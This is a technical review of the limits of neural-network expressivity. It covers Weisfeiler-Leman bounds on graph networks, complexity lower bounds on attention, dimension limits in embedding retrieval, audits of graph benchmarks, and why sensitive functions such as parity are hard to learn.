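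If "no" may also mean an output of exactly 0, identifiers help, because the outputs for "yes" can then come arbitrarily close to 0. A practical network can use identifiers to exceed 1-WL by letting its answer vary with them, or by accepting tiny differences between "yes" and "no". Identifiers are common in practice. For example, the coordinates of atoms are identifiers, since no two atoms are in the same place.

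### What it costs to reach 1-WL

With anonymous nodes, 1-WL is a correct upper bound on the expressivity of message-passing networks, but the claim that they reach it leaves out the resources they need to do so. In *How Hard Is It for Message-Passing GNNs to Simulate One Step*, Cui, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked how many layers a network needs to simulate one round of 1-WL when message size is limited.

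One layer looks sufficient, since each node only needs its own colour and those of its neighbours. The difficulty lies in HASH, which has to turn this information into a new colour from a limited palette. There are far more possible combinations than colours, so any fixed rule must sometimes give two different combinations the same colour. A network whose weights do not depend on the graph can avoid this only if distant nodes coordinate their choices. Cui and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to

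D + m/(wp),

where D is the largest distance between two nodes, m the number of edges, w the number of values in a message and p the number of bits in each value. For a million edges and messages of 128 values with 32 bits each, m/(wp) is about 244.

The network needs very little communication if it can use a random hash function and occasionally fail. Two different combinations rarely get the same colour if the palette is large enough. Cui and colleagues show that one layer is enough with a palette of at least 3n²/(2q) colours, where n is the number of nodes and q the accepted chance of failure. For 1,000 nodes and a 1% chance of failure, that is 150 million colours, or messages of about 28 bits. One layer is also enough if the weights may depend on the graph, as in Morris and colleagues' construction, but finding such weights can again require communication across the whole graph.

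Theorems about recurrent networks have a similar gap. Hava Siegelman and Eduardo Sontag proved in 1995 that recurrent networks can simulate any computer program, given unlimited time. Proofs like this rely on storing unlimited information in a single number. For example, a network can store a stack of digits as a decimal fraction. To add the digit 4 to 0.312, it divides by ten and adds 0.4, which gives 0.4312. To remove the 4, it multiplies by ten and drops the whole part. But a 32-bit number holds only about seven decimal digits, so adding an eighth pushes out the oldest.

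According to Hahn's review, recurrent networks with unlimited precision can recognise all deterministic context-free languages, which include nested brackets. With finite precision, simple recurrent networks and GRUs (a design with gates that control what the state keeps) recognise only regular languages, the languages that finite-state machines can recognise. LSTMs, another gated design, can also recognise some languages that require counting.

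### The running time of attention

Some bounds concern how fast one can compute a function. Standard attention compares each of n queries with each of n keys, so its running time grows as n². Researchers have argued against faster alternatives by citing lower bounds on running time, which suggest that any such alternative must be worse in some other way. Most of these bounds rested on a conjecture that was disproved in October 2026.

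*Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) contains one of the strongest hardness results. It concerns algorithms that approximate attention when all the values to be averaged lie between 0 and 1. Always answering ½ guarantees an error of at most ½ without looking at the input. The paper proves that no algorithm with a running time of n²⁻ᵠ, for any q > 0, can guarantee a smaller error on every input. This holds once the vectors have on the order of log n dimensions and entries on the order of √(log n). If either is slightly smaller, algorithms with nearly linear running time achieve tiny errors. Earlier theorems had ruled out only extreme accuracy in this range, such as an error of n⁻ᶜ for some large constant C.

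The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH). The *k-SAT* problem asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most k of the variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. SETH states that for every ε > 0, there is a k for which k-SAT cannot be solved in 2⁽¹⁻ᵋ⁾ⁿ steps.

A short reduction shows how SETH could limit a problem with a quadratic running time. It splits the n variables of a k-SAT formula into two halves, each with N = 2ⁿᐟ² possible assignments. It then turns each half-assignment into a vector with a 1 for every condition the half-assignment leaves unsatisfied and a 0 for every other condition. Two half-assignments, one from each half, together satisfy the formula exactly when their vectors are orthogonal, meaning they have no 1 in the same place. An algorithm that finds an orthogonal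 pair in N²⁻ᵟ steps would solve k-SAT in about 2⁽¹⁻ᵟᐟ²⁾ⁿ steps, which would contradict SETH. Further reductions lead from problems of this kind to attention.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently published algorithms that refute SETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the algorithms' running time as 2 to the power O(n·log log n/√(log n)) for every fixed k. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so a faster algorithm for orthogonal vectors would no longer contradict anything known about k-SAT. The reductions are still correct but have lost their source of hardness. *Unconditional Boolean Dynamic Lower Bounds from Disjointness* (2026) describes the same situation for problems whose input keeps changing.

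Haverbeck and colleagues present all the attention bounds they compare, including their own, as consequences of SETH. Because SETH is false, those derivations no longer support the bounds. The main candidate to replace it is the *orthogonal vectors conjecture*: given two lists of N vectors, finding a vector in one that is orthogonal to a vector in the other takes nearly N² steps, even when the vectors have only a constant times log N dimensions. SETH implies this conjecture but not the reverse, so the conjecture can be true even though SETH is false. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, reports that the conjecture is still open and that the new k-SAT algorithms are not known to refute it.

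Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, list quadratic bounds on attention that need only the orthogonal vectors conjecture, so these still stand if it is true. A 2023 theorem covers exact and approximate attention in dimensions that grow faster than log n, and a 2026 result extends to dimensions that grow more slowly. Haverbeck and colleagues' theorem relies instead on a hardness result for finding the closest pair between two sets of vectors, which they state under SETH. Their bound still stands only if that result also follows from the orthogonal vectors conjecture.

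Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, under which no algorithm can solve a satisfiability problem of length L in 2 to the power L¹⁻ᵋ steps for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with it, and many bounds for other hard problems still hold under it with slightly smaller exponents. But it cannot support a quadratic bound on attention, because a faster algorithm for orthogonal vectors would only give a k-SAT algorithm that takes 2⁽¹⁻ᵟᐟ²⁾ⁿ steps, which is much slower than the ones that now exist.

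Chukhin proved, without assuming any conjecture, that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need nearly N² gates to find an orthogonal pair if the number of dimensions is a large enough power of log N. Ordinary computers are much more powerful than such circuits, so this supports the conjecture only weakly.

These bounds depend on the dimension, whether or not the conjecture holds. For any fixed dimension d, Huang and Chen found an algorithm that computes attention almost exactly in about n^(2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1)) steps, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. This is nearly linear for d = 2 and d = 3, but for d = 64 the exponent is about 1.94, so the algorithm is barely faster than quadratic. They also proved that a faster algorithm would improve on the best known method for finding the key with the largest dot product for each query, a classical geometric problem.

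Even if the conjecture is true, the bounds apply only to algorithms guaranteed to work on every possible input. They do not rule out a fast approximation that works on the queries and keys found in real text.

### How many dimensions a search engine needs

In *embedding-based retrieval*, a model turns every query and document into a vector, and the search engine returns the documents whose vectors have the largest dot products with the query's. Suppose that for every set of k out of n documents, there should be a query that retrieves exactly that set. The number of dimensions the vectors need depends almost entirely on whether the relevant documents must score higher than the others by a clear margin or by any amount.

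If any difference counts, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of documents, by a theorem from 1985. For k = 2, that means five dimensions, even for a trillion documents. The idea is to give document i the vector (1, i, i², i³, i⁴), so that the dot product with a query vector is a polynomial in i whose coefficients are the query's entries. To retrieve documents a and b, use the polynomial

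½ − (i − a)²(i − b)².

It equals ½ when i is a or b. For every other whole number it is at most −½, because the product of the two squares is then at least 1.

But most retrieval models scale their vectors to length one. The entries of the document vectors become enormous as i grows, so scaling shrinks the differences between scores to almost nothing. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) calculates the *margin* that a construction with 2k + 1 dimensions guarantees, meaning the distance between the scores and the threshold that separates relevant from irrelevant documents. For a million documents and k = 2, the formula gives about 4·10⁻²⁶, which is so small that any rounding of the vectors would destroy it.

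Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, set out to show that the dimension of the vectors limits what such models can retrieve. The first version of their paper used a bound without a margin, which depends on k but not on the number of documents. The current version requires every relevant document to score at least 2γ higher than every irrelevant one. Two queries that retrieve different sets must then be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around all the query vectors do not overlap. All these balls fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes in d dimensions gives

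d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of k documents. With γ = 0.1, a million documents require at least 12 dimensions for k = 2, 425 for k = 100 and 3,296 for k = 1,000. Web-scale search engines mostly use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, so the last requirement would rule them out. The bound without a margin gives only about 2,000 dimensions for k = 1,000, however many documents there are, and about 200 for k = 100.

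Bangachev and colleagues then showed that the largest possible margin, about 1/(2√k), requires k·log(n/k) dimensions, up to a constant factor. Requiring a margin therefore makes the dimension depend on the number of documents, but only logarithmically. Bangachev and colleagues see this as the reason models with about 1,000 dimensions work well on very large collections, whereas Weller and colleagues stress that users may want ever more combinations of documents. Both readings are compatible with the theorems, because they concern different values of k and different assumptions about which sets people search for.

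Weller and colleagues also tested the limit directly by optimising the vectors for k = 2 without any text. For 100 documents, the optimisation needed more than 18 dimensions, although their bound requires only 4, and 5 are enough without a margin. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that 1,024 dimensions could handle all pairs of about four million documents. Much of the gap between the bound and these results comes from the optimisation method. When Bangachev and colleagues replaced the training objective, InfoNCE, with the sigmoid loss, the optimisation succeeded in far fewer dimensions.

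## Whether the limit matters on real data

Even a bound that holds for the network matters only if the data contain cases where it makes a difference, which is the second premise of the argument for choosing architectures by their expressivity. For graph networks, researchers can test part of this premise without training a model.

### The highest accuracy that 1-WL allows

To find the highest accuracy the 1-WL bound allows on a dataset, one runs 1-WL on all the graphs, groups those with the same colour counts, and gives each group its most common label. If three of the five molecules in a group are toxic, a message-passing network without node identifiers can classify at most three correctly. The network's accuracy ceiling is the sum of these maximums over all groups, divided by the number of graphs.

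In 2022, Zopf computed this ceiling for 11 datasets that earlier papers on more expressive networks had used. The table shows seven of them, with all results in percent and for a single round of 1-WL. A graph counts as identified if 1-WL separates it from every other graph in the dataset, leaving out graphs that have exact copies. The last three columns show how well an MLP trained on the colour counts, a one-layer GIN and a one-layer GCN fitted the data.

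| Dataset | Graphs | Identified | Ceiling | MLP on colours | GIN | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 188 | 32.3 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 100.0 | 91.0 |
| NCI109 | 4,127 | 94.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 88.1 | 76.9 |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 92.6 | 76.6 |
| COLLAB | 5,000 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 97.9 | 76.2 | 71.7 |
| IMDB-B | 1,000 | 100.0 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 66.0 |
| IMDB-M | 1,500 | 100.0 | 63.3 | 63.2 | 59.5 | 37.9 |
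| REDDIT-M-5K | 4,999 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 59.7 | 57.3 | 50.6 |

One round identified every graph in eight of the 11 datasets. The exceptions were three collections of small molecules, of which MUTAG was by far the worst. Even on MUTAG, the highest possible accuracy after one round is 95.7%, or 180 of 188 molecules, because molecules with the same colour counts usually have the same label. After three rounds, it is 100%.

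The low ceiling on IMDB-M comes instead from identical graphs with different labels. Each graph in this dataset shows which actors have appeared in films together, and the label is a film genre. Only 19% of the graphs are unique. For example, if all the actors in a graph come from a single film, they are all connected to each other, whether the film is a comedy or a romance. Any architecture that ignores the numbering of the nodes must make the same prediction for identical graphs, however expressive it is.

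Subramonian and colleagues confirmed this in 2023 by recomputing the ceiling with graphs grouped together only if they are isomorphic. This is the ceiling for a network with perfect separation power, and for IMDB-M it was also 63.27%. They did the same for eight other benchmarks, including three citation networks in which the task is to classify nodes. On all nine, the ceiling for 1-WL after three rounds equalled the ceiling for perfect separation to two decimal places. The 1-WL limit therefore does not lower the accuracy a network could reach in principle on these benchmarks.

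Replacing the 1-WL colours with more expressive features can even lower the highest achievable accuracy. Counts of motifs (small patterns such as triangles) capture some differences that 1-WL misses, but Zopf calculated that they allow at most 75.5% accuracy on the molecule dataset NCI1, compared with 99.5% for one round of 1-WL.

### What a high ceiling leaves open

A high ceiling is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any description detailed enough to distinguish the graphs in a dataset gives a high ceiling by letting the best possible model memorise them. Zopf also computed ceilings for zero rounds of 1-WL, where the model's only input is the number of nodes with each label, with no information about the edges. This ceiling is 100% on DD, a dataset of 1,178 proteins with 89 node labels, and 91% on NCI1.

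Suppose the label is whether a molecule contains a five-membered ring, and every molecule in the dataset has a different chemical formula. The ceiling for a model that only counts atoms is 100%, but the model can reach it only by memorising each formula, which does not help it classify new molecules. A message-passing network could have the same problem on a dataset whose labels depend on rings. The ceilings alone therefore do not establish Zopf's conclusion that good performance does not require more expressive networks. They show that 1-WL does not prevent a network from fitting these datasets, which is only part of the second premise.

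The audit by Subramonian and colleagues points to the same problem, finding that knowing which graphs are isomorphic gives almost no information about the labels beyond what one would expect by chance. A lookup table with one entry for nearly every graph reaches the ceiling but has no entry for an unseen graph.

Trained networks often fell far short of the ceilings. The MLP on colour counts came within 0.1 points of the ceiling on ten of the 11 datasets, so gradient descent can use this information when it is supplied directly. GIN, which must compute its own version of the colours, fell short by 7 points on PROTEINS, 22 on COLLAB and 43 on REDDIT-M-5K. Poor generalisation cannot explain the shortfall, because these scores measure how well the networks fitted the data. The 1-WL limit cannot explain it either. Zopf suggests that better training would close some of the gap.

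Limited separation power does explain one set of failures, but these occur in a network weaker than 1-WL. The graph attention network GAT, which computes a weighted average of the neighbours' vectors, scored 51% on the two-class datasets without node features, 34% on the three-class dataset IMDB-M and 21% on the five-class one. This is about as good as guessing, as the theory predicts for averaging networks when all nodes start with the same vector.

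In the table, GIN fitted 100% of MUTAG, which is inconsistent with the calculated ceiling of 95.7% for any network limited to one round. Either GIN had information that the ceiling calculation left out, or the two set-ups differed in some other way.

### Measuring expressive power

Subramonian and colleagues also questioned whether k-WL measures the right thing. They borrowed a method from the social sciences, where researchers distinguish a concept that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, from the procedure for measuring it. A good procedure is reliable, meaning it gives the same result each time, and valid, meaning it measures what people intend. Comparing an architecture with k-WL is reliable because the test is deterministic, so the question is whether it is valid.

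To find out what people mean by expressive power, they surveyed 18 practitioners, 14 of whom had experience proving expressivity results. Asked to define the term in their own words, 13 mentioned telling non-isomorphic graphs apart and six mentioned approximating functions on graphs. In response to more specific questions, ten thought that an expressive architecture should give similar graphs similar vectors, and eight did not. The respondents also disagreed about whether the learned weights or the data distribution are relevant to expressive power.

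An architecture that matches 1-WL may not do what the ten respondents expect. Removing one edge from a six-node ring turns it into a path, which 1-WL immediately distinguishes from the ring. Turning the ring into two triangles takes four changes (removing two edges and adding two), yet 1-WL cannot distinguish the triangles from the ring. k-WL is therefore a poor measure for tasks such as predicting how many edits it takes to turn one graph into another. Subramonian and colleagues consider it a good measure for counting small patterns, because an architecture as powerful as k-WL can count patterns of up to k nodes.

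Respondents rated how informative expressive power is about performance on real tasks at 3.4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave generalisation a priority of 5.0 and expressive power 4.2. These averages are rough because there were only 18 answers, but most respondents work on expressivity proofs, and even they did not have much confidence that such proofs predict performance.

Subramonian and colleagues recommend that researchers also define expressive power by results, so that a network counts as expressive for a task if it does well on a good benchmark for that task. This would settle some of the disagreements. But expressive power defined this way is itself a measure of performance, so it cannot help predict performance, and prediction is the reason for ranking architectures by expressivity.

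### Are the benchmarks too easy?

Defenders of more expressive networks can reply that the audits are better evidence about the benchmarks than about 1-WL. Subramonian and colleagues partly agree, noting that their benchmarks are poor tests of harder tasks such as counting triangles, and they call for more rigorous benchmarks. Most of the graph datasets in the two audits are also old and small, with a few thousand graphs or fewer.

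More recent work raises the possibility that some benchmarks hardly test graph learning. Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, replaced the bonds in three molecular datasets with a Cayley graph, a fixed pattern in which every node has the same number of neighbours and which contains no information about which atoms are bonded. Across three message-passing designs, the Cayley graph matched or beat the real one in five of nine comparisons. The evidence is noisy, with three runs per result and standard deviations of up to 12 points. The bonds also clearly mattered in some cases, such as on the dataset MOLBBBP, where GIN scored 66.7 with the real bonds and 58.4 without them. But if a network gains nothing from knowing the bonds, it is unlikely to gain much from finer distinctions between arrangements of bonds.

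*No Metric to Rule Them All* (2025) turns this kind of experiment into a general test of datasets. It perturbs the graph structure or the node features to check whether each carries task-relevant information that the other lacks.

Weak baselines are another problem because they make new architectures look better than they are. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used a language model to collect 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. About 67% of the papers analysed contained at least one result that was significantly worse than a value already published for the same method. When Ritzert replaced such results with the best published value, the method's distance to the top result on that dataset shrank by at least half in 38.5% of cases. Of the 2025 conference papers that used at least one of five major benchmark groups, 42.4% still used a group of old,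 small node classification datasets on which an MLP that ignores the graph often does as well as any graph network. On one of these datasets, Cornell, the best known MLP result beats every graph method in 57% of the papers that report on it.

### Simple baselines against expressive networks

Better tuning has removed much of the apparent advantage of newer designs. On PCQM4Mv2, a large dataset of molecules, papers on *graph transformers*, which let every node attend to every other, commonly report errors below 0.09. They compare this with a 2021 figure of about 0.12 for GINE, a version of GIN that uses edge features. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues tuned a larger GINE with 20 layers and reached 0.0913. The best graph transformer in their comparison reached 0.0832, so the remaining gap is less than a quarter of the original.

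Luo, Shi and Wu (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Classic GNNs for Graph-level Tasks*, did the same on a larger scale. They added six standard techniques, such as dropout and residual connections, to GCN, GIN and a third message-passing network called GatedGCN. At least one of the three ranked among the top three methods on each of 14 datasets, and on eight datasets one of them came first. The results are similar in Ritzert's newer and much broader collection, where message-passing networks hold the best result on 47.2% of datasets and graph transformers on 39.1%. On whole-graph tasks, the transformers are slightly ahead, with 49.6% against 43.0%.

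These comparisons do not test whether 1-WL power is enough, because one of the six techniques can take a network beyond it. This technique is a *positional encoding*, which adds information about each node's place in the graph to its features. For each node, Luo and colleagues compute the probability that a walk that moves to a random neighbour at each step is back at its start after a given number of steps. In a triangle, two of the eight possible three-step walks return, so the probability is ¼. In a six-node ring it is 0, because a walk can return only after an even number of steps. A message-passing network with this encoding can therefore separate two triangles from a six-node ring, which 1-WL cannot do without the encoding. Graph transformers also get their extra power from encodings that carry finer information than 1-WL, according to Ma, Pal and colleagues (2025) in *Plain Transformers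 Can be Powerful Graph Learners*.

A fairer test adds information beyond 1-WL to a simple model and measures the gain. von Moos, Alain and Rieck (2026), in *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants*, did this on 26 datasets with XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. They gave it various combinations of inputs:

- the sum of the node features, which ignores the edges
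- sums that also pass features between neighbours for several rounds, which imitates message passing without any trained weights and has at most the power of 1-WL
- *graph invariants*, numbers that describe the whole graph and do not depend on how its nodes are numbered, such as the sum of the distances between all pairs of nodes.

Where the invariants improved the results, they helped the model that ignored the edges more than the one that imitated message passing, evidently because the imitation had already captured much of the useful structure. On some datasets, including PCQM4Mv2, the imitation improved on the plain sums, and the invariants then added almost nothing. With all the inputs together, XGBoost was not significantly worse than the best published method on three standard collections of benchmarks, and it beat every published model on new datasets about network flows.

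The same paper tests more directly whether separation power predicts performance. Together, the invariants separate 292 of 400 pairs of graphs that 1-WL cannot tell apart. A subset of just four separates the same number, but it gave smaller improvements on the real datasets than the full set did. Von Moos and colleagues conclude that expressivity, measured on such pairs, predicts task performance poorly. *Graph Representational Learning* (2025) notes that more expressive networks have also beaten standard ones on benchmarks where they separate no additional graphs, so their advantage there must come from something other than separation power.

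*Graph Learning via Logic-Based Weisfeiler-Leman Variants and Tabularization* (2025) gives a quicker check. It converts the colours from variants of 1-WL into a table and trains an ordinary classifier on it. This takes seconds and was competitive with graph networks and graph transformers on 14 benchmarks. If the classifier does best with zero rounds of colouring, the edges add nothing to the node labels, so there is no reason to look for a more expressive network.

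### Tasks where the limit binds

The limit matters when the answer depends on something that 1-WL cannot detect. The clearest cases are artificial. For example, *Computing and Learning on Combinatorial Data* (2025) uses 1,000 graphs, half built from two triangles and half from a hexagon, on which a message-passing network can reach at most 50% accuracy. Among real tasks, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* gives predicting molecular properties that depend on counting rings as a case where the limit matters. For many node classification tasks, however, it describes the main obstacles as a lack of data and *over-smoothing*, in which the vectors of different nodes become more alike as the number of layers grows.

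The effect can be large on the molecular dataset ZINC, where models predict a solubility score that includes a penalty for large rings. Message-passing networks cannot count rings in general. Removing the random-walk encoding, which supplies information about rings, nearly doubled the error of Luo and colleagues' tuned GIN, from 0.065 to 0.123. But the original, untuned GIN had an error of 0.526, so most of the improvement came from techniques that add no power beyond 1-WL. Removing the features that describe the chemical bonds raised the tuned model's error about as much as removing the encoding, to 0.122.

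ZINC is also an unusual target. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues point out that standard chemistry software can solve the task easily, so success on it has little practical value. On the datasets with more than 100,000 graphs, Luo and colleagues found that the encoding made little difference, and they suggest that networks rely on it less when they have more data. More data cannot increase a network's separation power, so if they are right, the encoding helps on small datasets partly by making structure easier to learn. The large datasets also involve different tasks, such as predicting the names of functions in computer programs, which may not depend on rings.

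Invariants also brought large gains on QM9, the collection of molecules on which the higher-level networks of Morris and colleagues did well. The positions of the atoms in space seem to matter even more there. Von Moos and colleagues compare EquiformerV2, which uses these positions, with networks that receive counts of small patterns, which go beyond 1-WL. EquiformerV2 performs better by roughly a factor of 100. Much of what the weaker networks lack on QM9 is probably geometry, which is missing from the graph itself, so no amount of separation power could recover it.

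## What training finds among the functions a network can represent

Some tasks require a distinction that only the more expressive architecture can make. On these tasks, that architecture helps only if training finds weights that make the distinction, which is the third premise of the argument.

### Separating pairs of graphs in practice

The most direct test measures *realised separation*, the pairs of inputs that a trained network tells apart. *An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness* (Wang and Zhang, 2024) introduces BREC, a benchmark for this. Older benchmarks contained too few different graphs to be informative. One of them, EXP, has 1,200 graphs but only three substantially different pairs, and most recent networks score nearly 100% on it.

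BREC contains 400 pairs of non-isomorphic graphs that 1-WL cannot separate. It has 60 basic pairs of fairly small graphs and 140 pairs of regular graphs, in which every node has the same number of neighbours. Another 100 extension pairs lie between 1-WL and 3-WL in difficulty. The last 100 pairs use the construction with which Cai, Fürer and Immerman proved that the k-WL hierarchy has no highest level. These CFI pairs have up to 198 nodes per graph, and even 4-WL cannot separate some of them.

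Wang and Zhang train a separate network for every pair of graphs. The network processes both graphs with the same weights, and the loss is the cosine similarity of the two output vectors, or zero if the similarity is negative. Training therefore pushes the vectors apart until they are at least at right angles. The conditions are very favourable to the network, because it is tested on the same two graphs and does not have to generalise.

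Because computers round, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum, so a network can give slightly different outputs for two numberings of the same graph. To check whether a network separates two graphs despite this, Wang and Zhang renumber both at random several times, record the difference between the outputs each time, and test statistically whether the average difference is distinguishable from zero. They then run the same test on a graph and renumbered copies of itself. A pair counts as separated only if the test finds a difference between the two graphs and none between the copies.

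The table shows how many pairs some of the networks separated. It also includes 3-WL and SPD-WL, two colouring tests that need no training. SPD-WL is a version of 1-WL that uses the shortest-path distances between all nodes.

| Test or network | Basic (60) | Regular (140) | Extension (100) | CFI (100) | Total (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-WL test | 60 | 50 | 100 | 60 | 270 |
| PPGN | 60 | 50 | 100 | 23 | 233 |
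| KC-SetGNN | 60 | 50 | 100 | 1 | 211 |
| SSWL_P | 60 | 50 | 100 | 38 | 248 |
| I²-GNN | 60 | 100 | 100 | 21 | 281 |
| SPD-WL test | 16 | 14 | 41 | 12 | 83 |
| Graphormer | 16 | 12 | 41 | 10 | 79 |

PPGN has the same separation power as 3-WL, but it separated 58% of the pairs, while 3-WL separated 67.5%. The whole difference is on the CFI pairs, whose graphs are so large that information needs many layers to travel across them. Wang and Zhang found that adding layers does not reliably help, and they suspect over-smoothing. KC-SetGNN, which imitates 3-WL locally and needs less computation, separated only one CFI pair.

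SSWL_P, which runs message passing on a collection of subgraphs, can separate only pairs that 3-WL also separates. In theory it is therefore no more powerful than PPGN, yet it separated 15 more pairs. Wang and Zhang also report that how a network labels nodes within a subgraph affects how many pairs it separates, even among labelling schemes with provably equal power.

Outside the CFI pairs, PPGN, KC-SetGNN and SSWL_P all matched 3-WL exactly. Graphormer, a graph transformer that uses shortest-path distances, came within four pairs of SPD-WL, its theoretical upper limit. A network's theoretical class therefore predicted its results well on small graphs but poorly where using its full power takes many layers.

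### How large a difference has to be

A theorem about separation power counts any difference between two outputs, however small. For example, removing one edge from a ring of 1,000 nodes turns it into a path. 1-WL separates the ring from the path after one round, because the path's two end nodes have one neighbour instead of two. A one-layer network that sums the neighbours' vectors and then averages over all nodes also separates them. But only two of the 1,000 nodes have changed, so the outputs differ by 0.2% of the difference between the vectors for a node with one neighbour and a node with two.

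If the two graphs have different labels, later layers have to magnify the small difference between their representations by a factor of several hundred, and they also magnify other variation of the same size. The gradient for a weight that multiplies the difference is proportional to the difference, so training changes that weight slowly. A network can therefore be able to separate two graphs in principle and still treat them as nearly the same after any realistic amount of training.

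A small difference between a network's outputs is not always a fault, because the graphs themselves may differ by only one edge in 1,000. Judging whether the outputs are too close together therefore requires a measure of how different the graphs are. Sverdlov uses two such distances in the inequality that guarantees FSW-GNN's stability. The *doubly stochastic* distance starts from the adjacency matrices A and B of the two graphs, which have a 1 wherever two nodes are neighbours and a 0 elsewhere. If the graphs are isomorphic, some permutation matrix P satisfies AP = PB. The distance also allows fractional matchings S, whose entries are at least 0 and whose rows and columns each add up to 1, and measures how close AS can get to SB.

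For two triangles and a six-node ring, let every entry of S be 1/6. Every node in both graphs has two neighbours, so every entry of AS and of SB is 2/6. The products are therefore equal and the distance is zero, as it is for every pair of graphs that 1-WL cannot separate. The other measure, the *tree mover's distance*, unrolls each node's surroundings into a tree and calculates how much work it takes to turn one graph's trees into the other's.

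In Sverdlov's inequality, the lower constant c keeps the outputs for different graphs apart, and the upper constant C prevents a small change to a graph from causing a large jump in the output. If two pairs of graphs are equally far apart, their output distances can differ by at most a factor of C/c, called the *distortion*.

Jumps are also a problem in networks that use eigenvectors. The eigenvectors of a matrix derived from a graph carry information about where nodes lie in the graph, but they are ambiguous, since −v is an eigenvector whenever v is. A network called BasisNet avoids this by computing, for each eigenvalue, a projection matrix that does not depend on the choice of eigenvectors. According to *On the Expressive Power of Spectral Invariant Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and Maron, 2024), BasisNet can represent every function on graphs if one of its components is powerful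 enough, but it generally performs poorly with the component that is practical to run.

A later design, SPE, combines the projection matrices using smooth functions of the eigenvalues instead of processing each matrix separately. If two eigenvalues are almost equal, a small change to the graph can merge them. This changes BasisNet's inputs abruptly but hardly affects SPE's, and SPE performs much better. Zhang and colleagues proved that both designs have less separation power than 3-WL when they use the component that is practical to compute, so SPE's advantage does not come from matching 3-WL.

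### Parity when the relevant bits are unknown

The difference between representing and learning is clearest for parity. A network with one hidden layer can compute the parity of n bits using n hidden units. Two learning problems are called parity, and they are hard for different reasons. In one, the answer is the parity of an unknown subset of the bits, so training has to discover which bits matter. The other uses all the bits, so training doesn't have to find the relevant ones.

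For the hidden subset, the obstacle is that gradients carry almost no information about it. Write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the parity of a subset S is the product χ_S(x) of its bits. Suppose that a network with output f(x) trains on uniformly random strings, with half the average of (f(x) − χ_S(x))² as its loss. Let g(x) be the derivative of the output with respect to one weight. The gradient for that weight is then

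E[f(x)g(x)] − E[χ_S(x)g(x)],

where E is the average over all strings. The first term is the same for every S, so only the second can help to find the subset.

The parities of two different subsets agree on exactly half of all strings, so their product averages 0, and χ_S² averages 1. The parities therefore behave like perpendicular vectors of length one, and the squares of the averages E[χ_S g] over all subsets add up to E[g²]. With 30 bits there are 2³⁰ subsets, about 1.07 billion, so the square of the useful term averages E[g²]/2³⁰ over the subsets. This makes the term itself typically no more than 1/32,768 of the size of g.

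In practice, training estimates the gradient from a batch of examples. With B examples, the random error is around 1/√B of the size of g, so the useful term stands out only when B is about a billion. That is about the number of 30-bit strings, so there would be enough examples to fill a lookup table. The argument holds for any network, so a larger or more expressive architecture does not help. But it concerns the average subset, and training could still find a particular subset if the starting weights happened to suit it.

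The problem is much easier if the hidden subset is small. A set of 30 bits has only 4,060 three-bit subsets, so the useful term can be about 1/64 of the size of g, and a few thousand examples are enough to detect it. Benjamin Edelman and colleagues found in 2022 that transformers learn such sparse parities well.

Eran Malach, Gilad Yehudai, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Ohad Shamir proved in 2021 that gradient descent can learn a function with a deep network only if a shallow network can approximate it at least weakly. Theorists often show that depth matters by using functions that shallow networks cannot approximate even weakly, so gradient descent cannot learn those functions with deep networks either.

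The sawtooth function from Telgarsky's theorem is an example. With 2²⁰ straight pieces, it has 524,288 teeth. Each tooth is symmetric about its peak, so after the function's mean is subtracted, the tooth has exactly zero correlation with any straight line across it. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units has at most 1,000 bends, so its output is a straight line across all but at most 1,000 teeth. The network's correlation with the sawtooth is therefore less than 0.2% of the highest that any function with the same range of outputs could reach. A network 40 layers deep and three units wide can compute this sawtooth exactly, but gradient descent has no partly accurate approximation to improve.

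Depth can still help a network learn functions that a shallow network approximates roughly and a deep one closely. Malach et al.'s theorem does not rule this out, but the largest gaps between deep and shallow networks are not evidence that deep networks will learn better.

### Parity over all the bits

The argument about hidden subsets does not apply to parity over all the bits, because there is only one function to learn. Recurrent networks can learn it, but transformers usually fail, although constructions prove that they can represent it. Hahn and Rofin (2024) trace the difficulty to sensitivity in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*

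The *sensitivity* of a yes/no function on a string is the number of bits that change the answer when flipped individually, and the *average sensitivity* is its average over all strings of a given length. For the majority of three bits, the strings 000 and 111 have sensitivity 0, because flipping any one bit leaves the majority unchanged. The other six strings have sensitivity 2, so the average is 12/8 = 1.5. The table compares majority with parity and with FIRST, whose answer is yes when the first bit is 1.

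| Function | Average sensitivity, 3 bits | Average sensitivity, 101 bits | Strings of 101 bits with sensitivity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | 1 | 1 | none |
| Majority | 1.5 | 8.0 | 84% |
| Parity | 3 | 101 | none |

For n bits, the average sensitivity of majority grows in proportion to √n, while that of parity is always n, the highest possible value.

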